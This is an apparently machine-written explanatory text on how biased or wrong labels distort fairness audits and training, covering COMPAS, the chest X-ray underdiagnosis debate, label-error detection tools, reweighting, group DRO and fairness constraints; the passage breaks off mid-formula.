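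A common defence of COMPAS attributes its unequal error rates to different reoffending rates, since such gaps are nearly unavoidable for a calibrated score when one group reoffends more often. If 12 in every 100 white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups would have reoffended equally often, but the gaps in error rates would be larger than the measured ones for most ways of distributing those defendants between high and low scores.

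Other conclusions about COMPAS are just as sensitive to hidden reoffenders. The measured AUC is about 0.69 for both races. If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12% it could be from 0.51 to 0.84. COMPAS also passed a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but it would fail with just 20 hidden reoffenders if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough to make it fail.

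Wrong labels can also make a fair score look unfair. A score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The data recorded 13,552 white offenders as reoffending, and the score would pass the calibration test if another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded. For that to happen, police would have to miss only 6.9% of white reoffenders beyond the share they miss among black reoffenders. If the state lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest records, it might widen the racial gap in scores for no good reason.

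These figures are possible outcomes, and the extreme ones assume that hidden reoffenders are concentrated at particular scores. The plausible amount of hidden reoffending depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, but black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An audit based on arrests for violence is therefore more credible than one based on all arrests.

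*The Fragility of Fairness* presents a more general program for this kind of analysis, which reproduces the ranges that Fogliato and colleagues derived by algebra and lets auditors easily change the assumptions. The paper also warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. For instance, if an auditor assumes that police miss white reoffenders completely at random, the range for the 52% true positive rate shrinks to that single number. But that figure may be wrong if arrests depend on where officers patrol.

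### The dispute over chest X-rays

Medical researchers have argued about the same problem since 2021. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, totalling 707,626 images. The images came from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it labelled an image "no finding" if it found no disease in the report.

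The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classed as "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whom doctors see first, these misclassified patients would have to wait. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the rate was highest for patients under 20 who were also female, black or on Medicaid.

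The Stanford data and the combined collection showed the same pattern for women and younger patients. But in the NIH data, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. This exception is hard to interpret because the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying, and the test set had just 37 "no finding" images of patients over 80.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The models seemed to lean towards calling these patients healthy. They argued that random mistakes could not explain this, because models that were simply less accurate for some groups should have made more of both errors for those groups.

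#### The objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that three features of the data could produce such gaps. The groups differed in make-up, such as age, and in how often they had disease. Doctors might also have overlooked disease more often in some groups, which would make the labels wrong.

In the Stanford data, recorded disease rates differed by race and age. Among women over 40, 7% of images of white patients were labelled "no finding", compared with 9% for Asian and black patients. Among women under 40, the shares were 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for black patients. Because the models used one cutoff for everyone, lower disease rates alone could produce more missed disease and fewer false alarms, which is the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

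The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the groups differ only in their make-up or disease rates, the same signs in an X-ray still indicate the same disease in every group, and developers can adjust the training or the cutoffs. Bernhardt and colleagues think that if doctors have labelled the same signs as disease in one group and as healthy in another, the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again.

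Their main objection concerned the test data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any fault in the training labels was also in the test labels. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 people in group B were ill, but 50 of those 200 were recorded as healthy. A model that reproduced the records exactly would seem perfect, although it would miss a quarter of the ill patients. If a model instead found all 200, the audit would count 50 of them as false alarms. Its measured false positive rate would be 5.9% in group B and zero in a correctly labelled group A, so the audit would wrongly rate the first model as fairer.

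Bernhardt and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the original argument. To conclude that the models really miss more disease in some groups, one must assume that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the models could not have learned underdiagnosis from them. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the labels are noisy in any case. When researchers compared the software's "no finding" labels with radiologists' own readings, the F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was only 0.76.

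The letter does not claim that the models were fair, and part of its argument fits the results poorly. A fair model tested on labels that miss disease in women would seem to raise too many false alarms for women, but these models raised fewer. So wrong test labels alone probably did not make fair models look unfair.

Two remaining explanations fit the pattern better. Perhaps young black women who had X-rays at Stanford really were healthy more often than young white women. Or perhaps doctors missed more of the black women's disease, and the models learned to expect less disease in them. In either case, the records would contain the same 21% and 15%, and the models would make the same predictions. These are the two worlds from the start of this section, so neither side could settle the matter with these data.

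#### The reply and later evidence

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged some of this in their original paper. They wrote that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain the bias they were measuring, and that nobody had checked whether the labelling software worked equally well for all groups. They also reported another measure that gave the opposite result. Among patients the models classified as healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, because women and younger patients were less likely to be ill to begin with.

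A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), made a related criticism, and the original team answered both letters together. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news article in The Pathologist, the team agreed with several points about differences in disease rates, the difficulty of training on biased data and the labelling software. But it maintained that the data sets contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use such models.

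They had also argued in 2021 that the cause of a disparity matters less than it might seem. If a model misses more disease in black patients because the disease is rarer among them, the black patients who do have it are still at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable argument for equal opportunity as a goal, but it does not answer the objection about labels, because when they are wrong nobody knows how many ill patients the model misses.

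Later work has found the same pattern but not its cause. Yang and colleagues found it in CheXzero, but they measured it largely with the same kind of automatically extracted labels, so a fault in those labels would affect both studies. Their comparison with radiologists is more informative. On the same patients and with the same labels, the radiologists' rates of missed disease varied less between groups than the model's did, so different disease rates cannot easily explain all of the model's variation. Wrong labels could still explain it if the radiologists tended to miss the same disease as the people who supplied the labels.

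A model could come to treat the groups differently by inferring a patient's group from the image. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a 2024 finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that popular chest X-ray models can predict patients' race, sex and age from the images better than people can. The models used this information as a shortcut for diagnosing disease, relying on correlations in the training data that did not hold at other hospitals. Such a shortcut could let a model learn that young women are rarely ill, whether the training records were accurate or had missed young women's disease.

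On present evidence, these models miss more *recorded* disease in some groups than in others, which is reason enough not to use them for triage without further checks. How much of the gap reflects real disease is unknown. Finding out would take labels that don't repeat the original doctors' errors, such as those from later diagnoses or a fresh reading by several experts.

### Software that searches for wrong labels

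If re-examining every record is impractical, software might identify which ones to re-examine. These tools still face the two-worlds problem, so each has to assume something about how correct labels behave.

#### Tracing mistakes back to training examples

When a model misclassifies a test image, the training images that contributed most to the mistake may have wrong labels. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, looked for them with a formula that estimates how the loss on test image *k* would change if training image *j* counted slightly more:

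influence of *j* on *k* = −∇L_k · H⁻¹ · ∇L_j

∇L_j and ∇L_k describe how the loss on each image changes as the network's weights change, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. A positive value means the training image increases the error on the test image. The researchers averaged this value over all misclassified test images and flagged the training images with the highest averages. The formula avoids retraining the network thousands of times with one image left out each time.

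They tested the method on errors they had introduced themselves, relabelling 20% of the nines as fours in a set of handwritten fours and nines. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. The set had about 1,190 wrong labels and 10,600 correct ones, so roughly 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

The method worked much less well on X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. Wrong labels tended to have higher influence, but many correct labels also had high influence. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had a changed label, though a single example could be due to chance. The method may have done worse partly because the researchers applied it only to the last layer, since the full calculation is too slow for a large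 network.

Neither experiment tested whether the method can find errors concentrated in a demographic group. The nines were a stand-in for such a group, and the changed X-ray labels were spread over all patients with the disease. The method also depends on knowing which test images the model has misclassified. If the training and test labels wrongly mark the same kinds of patients as healthy, a model that repeats the error will be scored as correct, and there will be no misclassified image to trace back to the faulty training records.

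#### Outlines that are too large or too small

Some medical models outline tumours or skin lesions, a task called segmentation. The labels are outlines drawn by hand. If annotators draw tight outlines for one group and loose ones for another, a model can learn to do the same. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of how often the outlines seem wrong in each group and in which direction.

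The method divides the images into five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four. It then finds the pixels where a confident prediction contradicts the label. A group's estimated error rate is the number of these pixels relative to the size of the object. The error's direction is positive if most of these pixels are labeled as part of the object but predicted to be outside it, and negative if the reverse is true.

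The researchers first tested it on 30,000 photographs of faces, where they shrank some of the women's outlines and left the men's alone. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. When the share of women's outlines that were too small rose from 50% to 75%, the true gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. But the gap measured with the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so a developer using them would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

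The new measures did better, within limits. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the estimated error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, and the direction was correctly negative (−6.1%). When all of them were shrunk, the direction weakened to −2.9%, because the model had learned the smaller outlines, so its predictions no longer differed from them. The method assumes that enough correct labels remain in the affected group, or that the model can learn the right pattern from other groups.

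The other tests came closer to real conditions. In microscope images of cells, the researchers used two real styles of annotation but assigned them to artificial groups. As they added looser outlines, the estimated error rate fell only from 10.1% to 9.9%, perhaps because the two styles differed in only about 4% of pixels.

They also studied 2,394 photographs of skin lesions, each with outlines from two to five annotators. Before they injected any errors, the estimated error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. Annotators may draw worse outlines on darker skin, or the model may have more trouble detecting the edge of a lesion there. A fourth collection, whose labels nobody had altered, also had raised error rates, but it has no verified outlines to check them against. The method can therefore find injected errors, but its findings on real ones are unconfirmed.

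#### Auditing a data set before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that examines a data set before anyone has trained a diagnostic model on it. The tool scores every recorded attribute on two measures, whether the attribute describes the patient, such as age and sex, or how the data was collected, such as the hospital, the camera or the year. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label. *Detectability* is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text itself. An attribute that scores high on both could serve as a shortcut.

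Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, described an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* in August 2026. If some skin photographs come from a cancer clinic that often places a ruler beside the lesion, a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. It may then fail for patients who photograph their skin with a phone.

G-AUDIT found this kind of risk in 25,331 real photographs of skin lesions. These are some of its scores.

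| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height can indicate which camera or clinic it came from, even though it has nothing to do with cancer. To estimate how much this could hurt a model's performance, the researchers added an artificial mark that was as informative about the label as image height was. When they reversed the mark's relationship with the label in the test data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real model might not use image height at all.

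In a second data set, of 5,201 passages from medical records, the doctor's specialty was a stronger potential shortcut than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Relying on specialty can still affect groups unequally, because all the obstetrics patients in these records were women and about 95% of the patients in the children's department were black. An audit limited to race and sex could miss that the difference comes from specialty.

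*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the approach, designed for medical images. It used hundreds of trained models to show that the approach could find nearly invisible artificial marks added to the images. The later tests used real data sets. Experts found the flagged shortcuts plausible, but nobody had a full list of the faults to compare them with.

However, G-AUDIT uses the recorded labels as they are and is not designed to find wrong ones. In the example of 20% and 15%, group membership would have the same utility whether the disease was rarer in group B or doctors had missed a quarter of that group's cases. Drenkow and colleagues note that experts still have to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a legitimate sign of disease or a flaw in the data. To decide, the hospital would need to find out how group B's patients were diagnosed,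 and by whom.

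## What can reweighting the training data repair?

A developer who finds a fault in the training data but cannot collect better records can change how much each record counts. Training minimises the loss summed over all the examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so a mistake on an example with a weight of 10 adds as much to the total loss as the same mistake on ten examples with a weight of 1. Reweighting works with most learning algorithms and leaves the records unchanged.

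### Restoring a group's share

Importance weighting corrects a sample in which some groups are scarcer than they are in the population. Each example gets

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose group B makes up 20% of a hospital's patients but only 200 of its 10,000 training examples, or 2%. Reweighting gives each example from group B a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10 and each example from group A a weight of 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.816. The weighted totals are then 2,000 for group B and 8,000 for group A, the same proportions as among the patients. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B have complications, the overall rate is 10.4% in the raw records and the correct 14% in the weighted records.

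The weights add no information about group B. The hospital still has records of only 200 of its members, so its estimate of the group's complication rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, with or without weights. Estimates for the whole population also become less precise, because they now depend heavily on a few people. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

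effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is 10,000² / 26,531, or about 3,770. If outcomes vary equally within both groups, the 10,000 weighted records are about as informative about the population average as 3,770 records with equal weights and the right mix of groups. If the data included only 20 patients from group B, each would need a weight of 100, the effective sample size would fall to about 480, and one wrong label in group B would count 100 times.

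Rolf and colleagues proved that getting the mix of examples right is better than correcting it afterwards with weights. The weights that minimize random error depend on how much the loss varies within each group, not on how scarce the group is. If the loss varies equally in both groups, the best design includes the right number of people from each group and weights everyone equally. In their experiments, weighting helped when a group was underrepresented, but less than a good mix of examples did. If 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 records came from group B, the typical error in the group's estimated complication rate would be 1 percentage point instead of 3.

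Even with the correct shares, a simple model can still concentrate its errors on the smaller group. In the earlier blood-marker example, a single cutoff of 50 misclassifies a tenth of group B, and a cutoff of 40 misclassifies a tenth of group A. With the population's 80:20 mix, a cutoff of 50 gets 2% of all patients wrong and a cutoff of 40 gets 8% wrong, so training results in a cutoff of 50 and all the errors fall on group B. Developers who want the groups to have equal influence can give each half of the total weight. That requires weights of 25 for group B and 0.51 for group A, and reduces the effective sample size to 784. The two cutoffs then have the same weighted error rate, and any further weight on group B would move all the errors to group A. Reweighting can only change which group is misclassified here, because a model with a single cutoff is too simple to fit both.

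#### When the weights are wrong or useless

The hospital has to know the population shares. If it believed that group B made up 10% of its patients, it would use a weight of 5 and estimate the overall complication rate at 12%. Every type of person also has to appear in the data. If none of the 200 patients from group B is over 75, there are no older patients in that group to weight more heavily.

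The labels have to be correct too. If the hospital missed a quarter of group B's complications, it would have recorded 45 among the 200 patients instead of 60. Weighting turns these into 450 among 2,000, which is the same wrong rate of 22.5%.

Finally, reweighting works only if the recorded members of a group resemble the unrecorded ones. If a loan officer rejected people for good reasons that are missing from the files, a larger weight only gives more influence to the safer applicants the bank accepted.

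Reweighting groups also doesn't make uninformative features more informative. In Blattner and Nelson's credit models, giving minority applicants equal weight barely changed the accuracy gap, because the gap came mainly from the information in the credit files.

### Making the groups' outcomes equally common

Kamiran and Calders proposed another scheme, which they called reweighing, without the "t". Importance weighting changes how much each group counts, whereas reweighing keeps the groups' total weights the same and changes how common a positive label is within each group. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the weights as a way to remove discrimination from training data without altering any labels. For a person in group *g* with label *y*, the weight is

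*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The documentation of Holistic AI's fairness software describes the weight of a training example as an expected probability divided by an observed one. The expected probability is how common the example's combination of group and label would be if group and label were unrelated.

Suppose an employer recorded 400 of 800 applicants in group A and 50 of 200 in group B as suitable for a job. Overall, 45% are suitable, so if suitability were unrelated to group, group B would have 90 suitable applicants. Reweighting gives each of the 50 recorded ones a weight of 90/50 = 1.8.

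| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 400 | 0.90 | 360 |
| Group A, unsuitable | 400 | 1.10 | 440 |
| Group B, suitable | 50 | 1.80 | 90 |
| Group B, unsuitable | 150 | 0.73 | 110 |

Both groups now have a weighted share of 45%. Whether this is a repair depends on why the original shares were 50% and 25%. Half of each group may have been suitable, with the assessors overlooking half of the suitable people in group B at random, or the records may be right. The records would look the same in both cases, so the calculation produces the same weights.

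Suppose a model selects everyone whose predicted chance of being suitable is above 50%, and its features reveal each applicant's group. The table shows how high an applicant's true chance must be for the model to select them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors overlooked half of group B's suitable applicants, no weights | 50% | Never selected |
| The same records after reweighing | 55% | 58% |
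| Records correct, no weights | 50% | 50% |
| The same records after reweighing | 55% | 29% |

If the assessors overlooked suitable people in group B, reweighing removes nearly all of the disadvantage. Without it, the model would select nobody from group B, because even an applicant who was certain to be suitable had only a 50% chance of being recorded as suitable. A small difference remains because reweighing sets the share of positive labels to 45% in both groups, when the true share is 50%. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a version that leaves group A alone and increases the weight of group B's positive examples until they are as common as in group A. It shows that this version recovers well from label error that wrongly turns some of group B's positive labels into negative ones. In this example, group B's positive examples would get a weight of 3, and the model would select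 applicants from both groups whose true chance of being suitable is at least 50%.

If the records were correct, however, reweighing creates an error, because the model then selects group B applicants who have a 30% chance of being suitable and rejects group A applicants who have a 50% chance.

#### Reasons for equalising anyway

Kamiran and Calders give an example where outside knowledge favours equalising. Several researchers each survey hospital patients in a different region and judge whether they are anxious. If one researcher reports anxiety more readily, patients in that researcher's region will appear more anxious. Equalising the regions assumes that the difference comes from the researchers, not the patients. This is easier to defend than the same assumption about disease in two ethnic groups, because the survey team knows that a different person assessed each region and can compare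 the researchers' judgements of the same patients.

The law can also require a model to ignore a real difference. In March 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had historically had more accidents. Kamiran and Calders also discuss a bank that uses ethnicity to estimate whether an applicant's family could help with repayments. This could make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would still be illegal. In such cases, the developer deliberately removes an accurate pattern and should expect some loss of accuracy.

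Kamiran and Calders calculated the smallest possible loss for a model that starts out predicting every recorded label perfectly. If the total number of people selected has to stay the same, closing the gap between the groups' selection rates by one percentage point costs

2 × (group A's share) × (group B's share)

points of accuracy. In the hiring example this is 0.32 points, so closing the whole 25-point gap costs 8 points. But this is accuracy measured against the recorded labels. If the assessors overlooked 50 suitable people in group B, a model that judged everyone correctly would disagree with the records about those 50 and appear to be only 95% accurate. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

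### Weights that try to recover the true labels

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) try to derive weights from an explicit account of how labels go wrong. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the people who labeled the data were trying to be accurate, so the recorded labels depart from the truth as little as possible for a given amount of bias.

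In the simplest case, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplied every group member's odds of a positive label by the same factor, where the odds are the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. A developer can reverse this by weighting the group's positive examples more heavily than its negative ones. Because nobody knows the factor in advance, the algorithm searches for it:

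1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare the share of each group that the model flags with the share it flags overall.
3. If the share is too low for a group, raise the weights of the group's positive examples and lower those of its negative ones. If it is too high, do the opposite.
4. Train the model again with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

Jiang and Nachum proved that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count slightly more than before. The proof guarantees little for data sets of ordinary size. With ten features, the bound on the error shrinks with the 24th root of the number of examples, so halving the bound could take almost 17 million times as many examples. The bound shrinks faster if the features are closely related to one another.

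The assumption about odds also allows bias only in doubtful cases, because multiplying the odds changes nothing for someone whose true chance is 0 or 100%. But in the hiring example, the assessors overlooked half of even the most obviously suitable people in group B. A factor of 3 would bring the group's weighted share to the correct 50%, but an applicant with a true chance of 80% would get a prediction of 67%, and one with a true chance of 20% would get 25%.

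#### What the experiments could check

The researchers compared their method with two other ways of enforcing fairness, on five standard data sets and up to four fairness criteria. Their method left the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. In Adult, the census data, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. In the data on crime in American communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates are based on the recorded labels, so they don't measure whether the predictions moved closer to the truth.

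A test with handwritten digits could show that, because the researchers introduced the label errors themselves by changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An ordinary model classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the weighted model and 97.9% for a model trained on the original labels.

However, the researchers told the algorithm that 10% of the images should be twos, which is the true rate. A hospital that suspects its doctors of missing disease in group B doesn't know the group's true rate of disease, so its weights would be only as accurate as its assumption about that rate.

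### Why large networks can ignore the weights

All these schemes need the weights to influence what the model learns. The weights do this if the model cannot fit every training example, because they then affect which mistakes it makes. A logistic regression with 30 features and 10,000 patients usually cannot fit them all. But a large neural network often has enough adjustable parameters to classify every training example correctly, including those from the smallest group. The loss on those examples is then nearly zero, so multiplying it by 10 leaves little for further training to correct.

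Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with 17 different weightings then agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks each, but the weights clearly had little lasting effect.

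The result also held for a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. Under the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, although developers usually train such a model for only three or four. Many models in use may therefore have stopped training while the weights still had some effect. Byrd and Lipton weighted the two outcomes, not groups of people, but the explanation applies to both.

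#### Which perfect fit does training find?

Many models can fit the same training examples perfectly, and they may disagree about new people. Training a linear model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two outcomes. The examples closest to this boundary determine its position. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and the two extra copies do not move the boundary because they are in the same place as the first. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained what Byrd and Lipton had observed.

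Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to weights that change during training in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training without weights.) For a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the examples' features. Provided those features are not redundant, only one model reachable through such steps fits all the labels exactly. Weights can change how training reaches that model and how quickly, but not which model it reaches. The researchers illustrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training and two weighted methods ended with the same parameters.

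They also proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely, which no real training does. Zhai and colleagues point out, however, that in two earlier comparisons on real applications, such methods usually did no better than ordinary training.

#### Training for the worst-served group

The methods this result covers include group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the group where it is currently highest, instead of the average loss over everyone. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases the weights of groups with high losses. The developer does not have to choose the weights but must know which group each training example belongs to.

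*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and sex. Only 1,387 photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. The table shows test accuracy for three training methods.

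| | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, and group DRO made no difference to accuracy in the worst group. The other two rows use regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, either by penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) or by stopping training early. Neither method could then fit every photograph. Ordinary training lost accuracy on the rarest cases, and with the L2 penalty its accuracy in the worst group fell to 40% even on the training photographs. Group DRO instead lost a little accuracy in the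 other groups.

Both the amount and the type of regularisation affect whether reweighting helps. The penalty in the table is 1,000 times the usual one, and Zhai and colleagues proved that a penalty cannot help if it is too small to noticeably reduce the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weights, but that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. For a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another, Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised group DRO's accuracy in the worst group from 66.4% to 77.7%. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on regularisation makes a weight's effect depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the population, and no formula relates that setting to the effect. Developers have to try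 different settings and compare accuracy by group on held-out data that includes enough people from the smallest group.

Fixed weights can work almost as well as group DRO when developers tune the other settings carefully. In another comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, giving all groups equal influence raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of celebrities from 47.8% to 83.3%, while group DRO raised it to 88.9%. But in the sentence task, equal influence slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy, from 66.4% to 64.8%, because the rarest group received so much emphasis that other groups suffered.

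Group DRO carries a similar risk because it gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause. A group's loss may be high because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available features, or because its labels are wrong. In either case, the extra weight does little for the group and can make predictions worse for everyone else.

#### Larger models and smaller samples

Making a network bigger can make the problem worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on the celebrity photographs, weighting the four groups equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. They suggest that a large network can use sex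 as a shortcut to predict hair colour and memorise the few exceptions, which does not help it with new photographs of blond men. In simulations with groups of equal size, bigger models no longer had higher error in the worst group.

This suggests subsampling, or discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Removing examples takes away most of the evidence for the majority's shortcut, which repeating or weighting examples leaves in place. In the celebrity data, cutting every group to 1,387 photographs would keep only 3.4% of the total. Even so, Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small one trained on all of it, on average and in the worst group. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples changed a network's predictions when weighting did not.

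Subsampling is less attractive for a small data set. The hospital with 200 patients from group B would keep only 400 of its 10,000 records and lose most of its evidence about patterns the groups share.

#### Changing the loss instead

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that reweighting loses its effect because of the choice of loss, not the size of the network. Let *z* measure how confidently a model classifies a training example correctly. Cross-entropy falls roughly like e^(−*z*) as *z* grows, so an increase of 2.3 in *z* cancels a weight of 10. Since *z* keeps growing during training, a difference of 2.3 eventually becomes negligible relative to *z*. If the loss falls like 1/*z*, cancelling a weight of 10 requires a *z* ten times as large, and this tenfold difference persists as training continues.

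They proved that weights keep their influence on linear models with this kind of loss, then tested the loss on neural networks that fitted all their training data. With weights, the new loss gave test accuracy up to 9 percentage points higher than cross-entropy. According to their theory, if one outcome is ten times as common as the other, the rarer one should get a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the ratio, instead of 10. This result applies to a simplified linear model, and the researchers used smaller powers of the ratio in the network experiments.

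The new loss is not clearly better than the alternatives. Early stopping improved both losses, and cross-entropy with subsampling was a strong competitor. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) kept cross-entropy but rescaled the model's scores within the loss, so that training has to separate the rare cases by a wider margin. In a task with ten kinds of image, where five were 100 times as common as the other five, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified kind from 21.5% to 57.2%, and average accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7%.

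These results show that large networks can respond to adjustments for scarce groups, but the trade-off between groups remains. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) proved for a simplified model that larger adjustments for the minority reduce error in the worst group but lower average accuracy. In their simulation with 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the benefit ended once the adjustment matched the ratio between the group sizes, and beyond that point the majority had the higher error.

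The network experiments used image and language models that are small by current standards, so they are weak evidence about adapting today's foundation models. Developers can check whether they face the problem by measuring each group's accuracy on the training data. If it is close to 100% for every group, weights are unlikely to have much lasting effect without regularisation, subsampling or a different loss.

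### Matching the weights to the fault

The table assumes that the model responds to weights.

| Fault in the data | What weighting can do |
|---|---|
| A group is scarcer than in the population, but its recorded members are typical | Restore the group's influence, without making estimates for it more precise |
| Selection depends only on recorded facts | Correct the distortion, if every type of person had some chance of being recorded |
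| Selection depends on facts missing from the records | Leave the distortion in place or increase it |
| A type of person is missing altogether | Nothing |
| Features are less informative about one group | Little, since the missing information stays missing |
| Labels miss positive cases in one group | Correct much of the error, if the developer knows the group's true rate and the misses do not depend on unrecorded facts |
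| A proxy label understates one group's needs | Equalise the proxy, which still understates need if that group is sicker |
| Accurate records show a real difference between groups | Remove the difference from the predictions, which makes them less accurate but may be what the law requires |

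## Can fairness constraints recover the right model from flawed data?

A developer can add a fairness constraint instead of changing how much each record counts. Training then picks the model with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a criterion, such as equal opportunity, on the training data. This normally lowers accuracy, because the most accurate model may not satisfy the criterion. But if the training labels are wrong, the model with the fewest recorded errors may not be the most accurate one. Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a constraint can then improve accuracy.

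### How flawed records mislead ordinary training

One analysis assumes that group A's data are accurate and group B's are flawed. It also assumes that the best possible classifier flags the same share of each group, and that each person's true label differs from that classifier's prediction with probability η. Group B's data have one of two faults, which affects only people whose true label is positive. Either each of their records stays in the data with probability β, or each of their labels is changed to negative with probability ν. Training can use group membership, so it can learn a separate rule for each group.

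Among the people in group B whom the best classifier flags, a share 1 − η have the outcome and a share η do not. Ordinary training goes with the majority of the recorded labels. It will reject these people, and therefore everyone in group B, if

β(1 − η) < η when positive records disappear, or

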